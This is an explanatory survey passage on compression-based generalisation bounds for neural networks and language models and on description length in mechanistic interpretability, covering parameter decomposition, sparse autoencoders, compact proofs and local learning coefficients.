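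The first attempts concerned image classifiers, for which it is more reasonable to assume independent samples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) summarises them. Arora and colleagues (2018) measured how well each layer tolerates disturbances and used this to derive the description length of a compressed network. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the code length of the compressed network directly. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed projection expands into changes to all the weights, and then quantised the list. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues combined this technique with LoRA adapters and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, with documents as the samples, but they had to compress the models by a factor of more than 100. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi,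 Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this much compression severely harms a model's performance.

Extreme compression does less harm when the receiver already has a capable model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each prompt counted as one sample, and each subject had between 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts. The researchers trained a teacher with an ordinary adapter, then trained a student with a tiny adapter to imitate it, and rounded the weights of the student's adapter to five levels. The bound does not depend on how a model was trained, so the teacher's size adds nothing to K.

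The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, with an adapter almost 15,000 times smaller. Its guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original Qwen model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's actual accuracy. In the three subjects with about half a million prompts or fewer, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to an adapter of about one kilobyte. The guarantee assumes that the original model did not depend on the training prompts, which is hard to verify for public competition problems because they may have been in its pretraining data.

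For pretraining itself, a second 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues uses single tokens as samples. It compares the loss on each actual token with the expected loss on a token redrawn after the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average, so the differences behave like the winnings in a series of fair bets, where each stake may depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits the total winnings in such a series almost as tightly as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent values.

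This makes every token count, but the guarantee then covers new continuations of the training contexts, not new documents. A model that had memorised the exact next word everywhere would fail this test, but one that works only in contexts like those it trained on could pass. Finzi and colleagues consider it intuitive that generalising to new continuations should lead to generalising to new documents, but acknowledge that the connection is not fully understood.

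Language-model loss also has no upper limit, because a token's loss grows without bound as its probability approaches zero. The usual remedy is to mix the model's probabilities with a small share α of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token's loss can exceed ln(500,000), or 13.1 nats. The Occam limit of 0.26B for 4-bit weights is then 3.4 nats per token, which is more than the training loss of a typical language model.

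### Compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues improved on this by taking into account how much the loss actually varies. Azuma's inequality allows for every token's loss to swing across the full range. Their inequality, a version of one by David Freedman, uses the measured variation instead. If C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, the gap is at most

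C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

V is the vocabulary size, so ln V is the loss from random guessing. Σ measures how far the token losses stray from the values expected under the model's own probabilities. The third term accounts for mixing in random guesses, and the last is the rise in training loss from rounding the weights. The large factor ln V now multiplies C instead of √C, which makes that term smaller because C is well below 1.

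For a typical model with 3-bit weights and 20 training tokens per parameter, C is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats per token, which add up to about 1.8. If the training loss is 2 nats per token, the bound guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, a loss of at most 3.8 nats on new data, compared with 11 for random guessing. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7 on the training data and at most about 45 on new data.

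They evaluated the bound on Pythia models with at least 70 million parameters, using checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter and rounding the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. They left out the largest model (12 billion parameters) because it failed to quantise properly. Both the guaranteed loss and the training loss improved with size. However, the first and third terms depend only on C and the vocabulary, and at 4 bits they come to about 2.0 nats at every model size. Σ fell with size, roughly as 0.27 + 8,337/P^0.54 for P parameters, but between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters this fall reduces the gap by less than 0.2 nats.

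The guaranteed gap can vanish only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, based on the shape of the training curve. The difference between the loss and its limit shrinks roughly as D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens and β is about 0.37. The area between the loss curve and its final value, which is the prequential estimate of the model's size, then grows as D^(1−β). Doubling the tokens therefore increases this estimate by only 55%.

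For the Pythia models, the measured estimate was about 600,000 · √P bits, where P is the number of parameters. At a billion parameters this is 19 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits per parameter used to store the model in a 16-bit file. The estimate would fall below 4 bits per parameter only at around 20 billion parameters, which is beyond the measured range. The estimate is not the length of a valid code, so the guarantees derived from it are not rigorous.

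### Guarantees from requential codes

Requential coding provides the missing code, because its messages are enough to reconstruct the student model. Qiu and colleagues put the length of this code into the same bound. For the training data, they used all the real tokens the teacher had read, and they measured the student's loss on those tokens. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.035, and the two terms that depend only on C and the vocabulary fall from 2.0 nats to 0.64.

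For compute-optimal models, requential coding gave better guarantees than even the idealised 4-bit quantisation used in the compression tests, and its guarantees improved with scale on web text, images and characters. Quantisation was competitive only for small models trained on much more data per parameter.

The guaranteed loss for character-level models trained on 2 billion characters of English text fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Random guessing among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 training characters per parameter, the largest model had a guaranteed gap of 0.26 nats.

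A power law fits the fall in bits per parameter well when only the five largest models in each family are included. If the trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink to zero. None of these models has more than about a billion parameters, so extending the fit to current models is speculative. The gap would also shrink more slowly than the description, because the largest term for small C is √(2C), which falls by only 29% when C is halved. This term is already the largest in the character experiments. Finzi and colleagues think it is pessimistic and that a better treatment of unbounded losses could remove it.

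These guarantees use the expected length of the messages, so Qiu and colleagues also checked that the actual length would stay close to it. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimated that the fluctuation would be below 1% by the end of training.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee from prequential regret, using a theorem by Blum and Langford in which examples are randomly split into training and test sets. The guarantee relies on the same link between regret and description length as before, so it depends on the same condition, which nobody can check directly.

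### The compressed model and the original

All these guarantees apply to the model that the code describes. For Finzi and colleagues, that model is the rounded one mixed with random guesses, and for Qiu and colleagues, it is the student, not the teacher. Than and Phan (2025) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that a guarantee for a modified network may not be useful for the original, because nothing controls the relationship between the two.

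Their alternative, which applies to unmodified networks, divides the space of images into 200 regions and adds a penalty to the training error that depends on how the training images are spread over the regions. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the resulting upper limits on the error on new data were all below 56%. ResNet50, for example, had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 23.9% and a limit of 39.6% with the best division.

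However, the penalty does not depend on the network. With the same division, it is 26.5 percentage points for both ResNet50 and ConvNext Large, a much better classifier. Suppose every image had a random label and a lookup table stored all the training labels. The table's training error would be zero, so the theorem would limit its error on new images to 26.5%, but it would get 99.9% of them wrong. The theorem is supposed to cover models that depend on the training data, so this example contradicts it. The objection to earlier guarantees is sound, but these replacements do not seem reliable.

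Bazinet and colleagues answer the objection by measuring how often the original model and a compressed surrogate disagree. Whenever the original is wrong and the surrogate is right, their answers differ, so the original's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The Occam bound gives an upper limit on the surrogate's error rate, and a test on images that neither model trained on gives an upper limit on the rate of disagreement. These images need no labels.

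The tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with surrogates whose compressed adapters took up only 30 to 40 bytes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's test error | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Guaranteed limit for the surrogate | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| Original's test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Guaranteed limit for the original | 3.5% | 35.1% |

The limits for the original are useful but loose on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate is much worse than the original. What the adapters learned also contributes little to these limits. Before adding the adapter, Bazinet and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 surrogate on half of the training set, which does not count towards K. The search for the best guarantee then favoured adapters that improved the network little or not at all.

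The tightest limits, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, a method that involves no compression. Testing the original network on held-out labelled examples would give an even simpler guarantee. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99% confidence that the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, however long the network's description is. A compression bound is therefore more useful as a possible explanation of generalisation than as a guarantee.

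Bazinet and colleagues also used disagreement to check quantisation. For DistilBERT and GPT-2 models that classify product reviews, they guaranteed that rounding to 4 bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. Both versions were too large for a useful Occam bound. The method does not yet cover text generation, and for cross-entropy loss it needs labelled data.

### What a long code does not show

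A short description guarantees that a network's loss on new data is close to its loss on training data, but not that either loss is low. For example, an untrained network that a short program generates from a 64-bit seed has almost the same high loss on both.

A long description does not prove that a network will generalise poorly. The code may be inefficient, as the prequential code is for language models. A network can also store a million random bits without changing its answers to ordinary questions, which raises K by a million bits but leaves the test loss the same.

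For the same reason, a rising bound does not show that the test loss is rising. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, because from then on the code grew faster than the training loss fell. This is consistent with the model gradually memorising more data, but the code also includes whatever the model has forgotten, so the result does not show that one pass is the best amount of training.

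In some cases, even the best code for the exact network is too long to prove that the network will perform well on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of slightly different sizes. It classified new points well. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. This produced a dataset as typical as the original, but the network misclassified almost all of it.

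Bounds that rely on uniform convergence fail in these examples. They limit the difference between the loss on a dataset and the expected loss for all the networks that training might produce. For almost any dataset, one of those networks does badly on it despite a low test error, so a bound that limits the difference in both directions has to allow a gap of nearly 1. The Occam bound has a two-way version with the same description length K, so K must be at least 2N/ln 2 in these examples, or about 2.9 bits per training point, under any code fixed in advance.

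The argument applies to bounds on the exact trained network, including those that measure the size of its weights and PAC-Bayes bounds converted to cover a single network. It does not rule out a guarantee for a compressed network, because compression may remove the details that make the original fail on the moved points. It also doesn't affect the method of Bazinet and colleagues, which tests the original on fresh data instead of describing it. The network on the spheres generalises well, but no code fixed in advance can describe it briefly enough for the Occam bound to prove that it does.

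## Description length in interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a trained network and what each one does, in order to explain how the network computes its outputs. The architecture already divides a network into neurons, attention heads and layers, but one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and one computation can spread over many neurons. The same weights can be divided in many other ways, and some researchers look for the division that gives the shortest explanation. Others use a measure of complexity, usually the local learning coefficient (LLC), to find where in a network a computation takes place and when it forms during training.

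### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the complete list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. It trains the components to meet three conditions:

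- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them to produce its output on any one input.
- Each component is simple, which means that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) is designed to minimise the description length of the components the network uses on each input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them so that this partial network gives the same output as the original.

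Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One of these networks squeezes five inputs through two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Few inputs are active at a time, and only the weight matrix columns for those inputs matter, so the network has five mechanisms, one per column. APD found all five, whereas a singular value decomposition could find at most two because the matrix has only two rows. The mechanisms APD found pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short.

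Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + max(0, x) for a different input x. APD again found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues deleted half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the error rose only a little. It rose much more when the deleted half included the relevant components. The separation was incomplete, because some components also helped compute a second function.

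APD doesn't scale well, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The user also has to choose in advance how many components an input may use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids both problems by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of a column and a row. For a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights, each piece takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million.

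Their method, SPD, also trains small auxiliary networks to predict how important each piece is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty keeps g low. Removing all or part of a piece with g = 0 must therefore leave the output unchanged, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If two pieces cancel each other's effect on the output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so SPD has to count both as important. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones.

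### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the next version of the method, VPD, to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the embedding matrices. VPD removes unimportant pieces at random and also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

A short description of each input can be worthless. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example that reproduces the network's output on that example and has no other use. One component would then explain each example, but the collection would be a lookup table unconnected to how the network works. Requiring the unused components to be harmless in any combination rules this out, because the invented components would interfere with one another.

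VPD split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces and marked an average of 205 as important at each token. Using only those pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats per token, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Many pieces were active in recognisable situations. In an example they call cherry-picked, Bushnaq and colleagues hand-edited a piece that was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon. The edit changed those completions, with some side effects elsewhere.

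The decomposition is not yet robust. A search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces reached a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an extensive search can add up random interference from circuits the network hardly uses, but they think the decomposition can be made much more robust.

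This description is short for any one token, but not over all inputs. At any one token, the 205 important pieces contain between 315,000 and 790,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. This is 1–3% of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. Over all inputs, the 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is about as many as the weights. Listing which pieces are important takes roughly another 1,400 bits per token.

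The pieces also don't yet explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues drew diagrams of how strongly each piece influences others, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a diagram without the model. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of what the network does with them, and that they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

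*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models with a method called ASPD. It ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas VPD compares only the final output of the network. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, the language model chose correctly 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD. Guessing would give 20%.

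They also removed the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature. On the Qwen matrix, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. With VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

However, ASPD's training does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be harmless when removed in any combination, which were the conditions meant to tie the pieces to the network's own mechanisms. The description is also much longer than the weights. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 6,144 pieces for each. For a 768 × 768 attention matrix, the pieces contain 9.4 million numbers, sixteen times as many as the matrix itself. A description that people can read may need far more bits than the shortest encoding of the same weights.

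### Choosing a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations instead of its weights. They approximate each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. Taken to the extreme, this objective favours very large dictionaries in which a general feature splits into many specific ones.

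Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore judge a dictionary by the number of bits it takes to send the activations at a given accuracy. If the dictionary has m features, k of them are active and the strength of each takes b bits, one list of activations needs about

log₂ C(m, k) + kb bits,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. With 16,384 features, 32 of them active and 8 bits for each strength, this comes to 586 bits. Doubling the dictionary makes every active feature about one bit more expensive to name. If 31 features are still active, the total rises to 600 bits. If the larger dictionary reduces the number to 30, the total falls to 582, and the extra features pay for themselves.

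In a two-part code, the sender also has to transmit the dictionary. If each feature is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, adding 16,384 features lengthens the dictionary by about 100 million bits. If the added features save 4 bits per token, they shorten the total message only when the data is longer than about 25 million tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off between dictionary size and features per image on handwritten digits. A very large dictionary can store whole digits and describe each image with a single feature, while a small one needs many fragments for each digit. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their features were line segments similar to pen strokes.

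They also require that people can understand each feature separately and add up the results. Without this condition, an ordinary compressed file might score better on description length than every dictionary of features, although nobody could read it. Here description length only helps to choose among explanations that are already readable.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, propose also using the features to measure the model's complexity. If P of the m features are ever active on a dataset, their measure is P log(em/P), roughly the length of a list of those features. They use it to derive an upper limit on the model's loss. However, the measure leaves out all the weights of the language model and the autoencoder, which they treat as fixed before the test. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the model's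 measured loss would give a tighter limit. The measure therefore describes the variety of features a dataset activates, but gives little information about how much the network stores.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation of a model by whether it shortens a proof about the model's performance. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

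One can prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy without understanding how it works, by running it on every input. If each input is four numbers below 64, that takes 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. One can then check how the head treats individual numbers and pairs, and assume the worst case for everything else. This proof needs far fewer steps, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower because the worst cases rarely occur together.

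Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these assumptions accumulate across the steps of the computation.

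The length of a proof here means the computation needed to check it, not the number of bits needed to write it down. A program that tests every input would be an excellent proof by description length alone because it is very short, but it takes a long time to run. Measuring computation is closer to the time-limited approach of epiplexity, and it rewards finding structure that makes the proof faster to check.

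### Using the LLC to find structure

An LLC for the whole network is a single number, so it can't be used to locate a computation within the network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines two narrower versions. The weight-refined LLC lets the weights of one component vary and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

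Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the refined local learning coefficients (LLCs) of attention heads throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model. As training went on, heads with different roles developed distinguishable refined LLCs. For example, induction heads, which help to continue a sequence that has appeared before, separated from heads with other functions. The researchers also used these measurements to find a previously unknown circuit that recognises common combinations of several tokens.

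The refined LLCs of a network's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)² and each weight belongs to a different component, both components have a refined LLC of ½, because the loss rises quadratically when either weight changes alone. The two weights together also have an LLC of ½, because equal and opposite changes cancel, so adding the refined values would count the same constraint twice.

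The LLC can also distinguish between solutions that have the same loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied transformers that learn to classify strings of brackets. One algorithm could check whether the brackets are correctly nested, while another could check only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Both classify the training data perfectly, but they classify ")(" differently.

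When two solutions have equal loss, their free energies differ only in the λ log n term, ignoring smaller terms. If one solution's LLC is lower by 2, then with a million examples it is about 10¹² times more probable under the posterior. The LLCs also depend on the training data, so changing the data can change this ratio.

Wang and Murfet estimated how strongly each training example affects the LLC of each algorithm, then reweighted the examples to raise the LLC of the unwanted one. The strings that most strongly distinguished the two algorithms were almost nested or almost balanced in number. Retraining on the modified data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm. In a separate experiment, they used similar measurements to speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model.

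These experiments go further than a correlation because Wang and Murfet changed the data and observed the effect on what the networks learned. The prediction is about Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that gradient descent favors the same solutions. Finding out whether a network checks nesting or only counts parentheses still requires testing it on strings such as ")(".

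### A comparison with a known circuit

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared geometry with an independently identified circuit in a larger model, Pythia-1B. The model was given strings of nested brackets and had to predict the next closing bracket. By the end of training, it chose the right one about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal continuations too.

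The model has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are feed-forward blocks. Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues assigned roles to 26 of these components, such as encoding the brackets, tracking which were open, and choosing the closing bracket. They then measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints from training.

The usual way to estimate an LLC is to sample weights near the trained ones and average the increase in loss. At this scale, however, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its size. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the changes to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They calculated how sharply the KL divergence from the original predictions rises as a component's weights change. The average curvature of this divergence over all directions is proportional to the Fisher trace.

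They compared this curvature with the effect of ablating a component, which means setting its output to zero. Changes in the two measures between consecutive checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after correcting for the loss, the size of the weights and the stage of training. The correlation was positive for 97% of components. But it was almost as strong when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across the model.

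| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature (Fisher trace) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The average curvature mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. It barely distinguishes the bracket circuit from the other components, since the median correlation was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the others.

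The number of constrained directions is closer to what the LLC measures, and it is more specific to each component. But it hardly followed changes in ablation effect for components inside the circuit (0.09), though it did for those outside it (0.47). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, so the count stays about the same. Someone who relied on the count would miss the growing importance of the components that perform the task.

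Sensitivity to scaling gives by far the best agreement. This is less surprising than it looks, because Ji and colleagues measure it with a small intervention on the component, making its output slightly larger or smaller and recording how the predictions change.

Components that can replace one another cause further difficulty. Removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together did much more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with the sum of these individual effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing the heads together (0.03). For pairs of components, a separate measure of how they interact weakly predicted the extra effect of joint removal (correlations of about 0.15).

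The comparison covers one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, an LLC estimate ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation (correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Short codes without readable parts

A short description of a network's weights does not necessarily explain how the network works. A short program and a seed completely describe an untrained network, but its random weights contain no learned mechanisms. A receiver can get a trained network's exact weights by repeating the training run, but still has to work out how they compute anything.

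An LLC does not identify an algorithm either, since Cullen and colleagues found very different LLCs in networks that computed the same modular sums. A sudden change in the LLC during training can indicate when to look for a new mechanism, and a refined LLC can suggest where. To show that the network uses a particular part, and for what, an interpreter has to change that part and observe the result.

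Information that is easy to read from a network may still have no effect on its answers. Ji and colleagues could read the nesting depth of the brackets quite accurately from Pythia-1B's activations before any training, when the model could not yet do the task. Their evidence that the trained model uses its record of open brackets is that removing the record lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.
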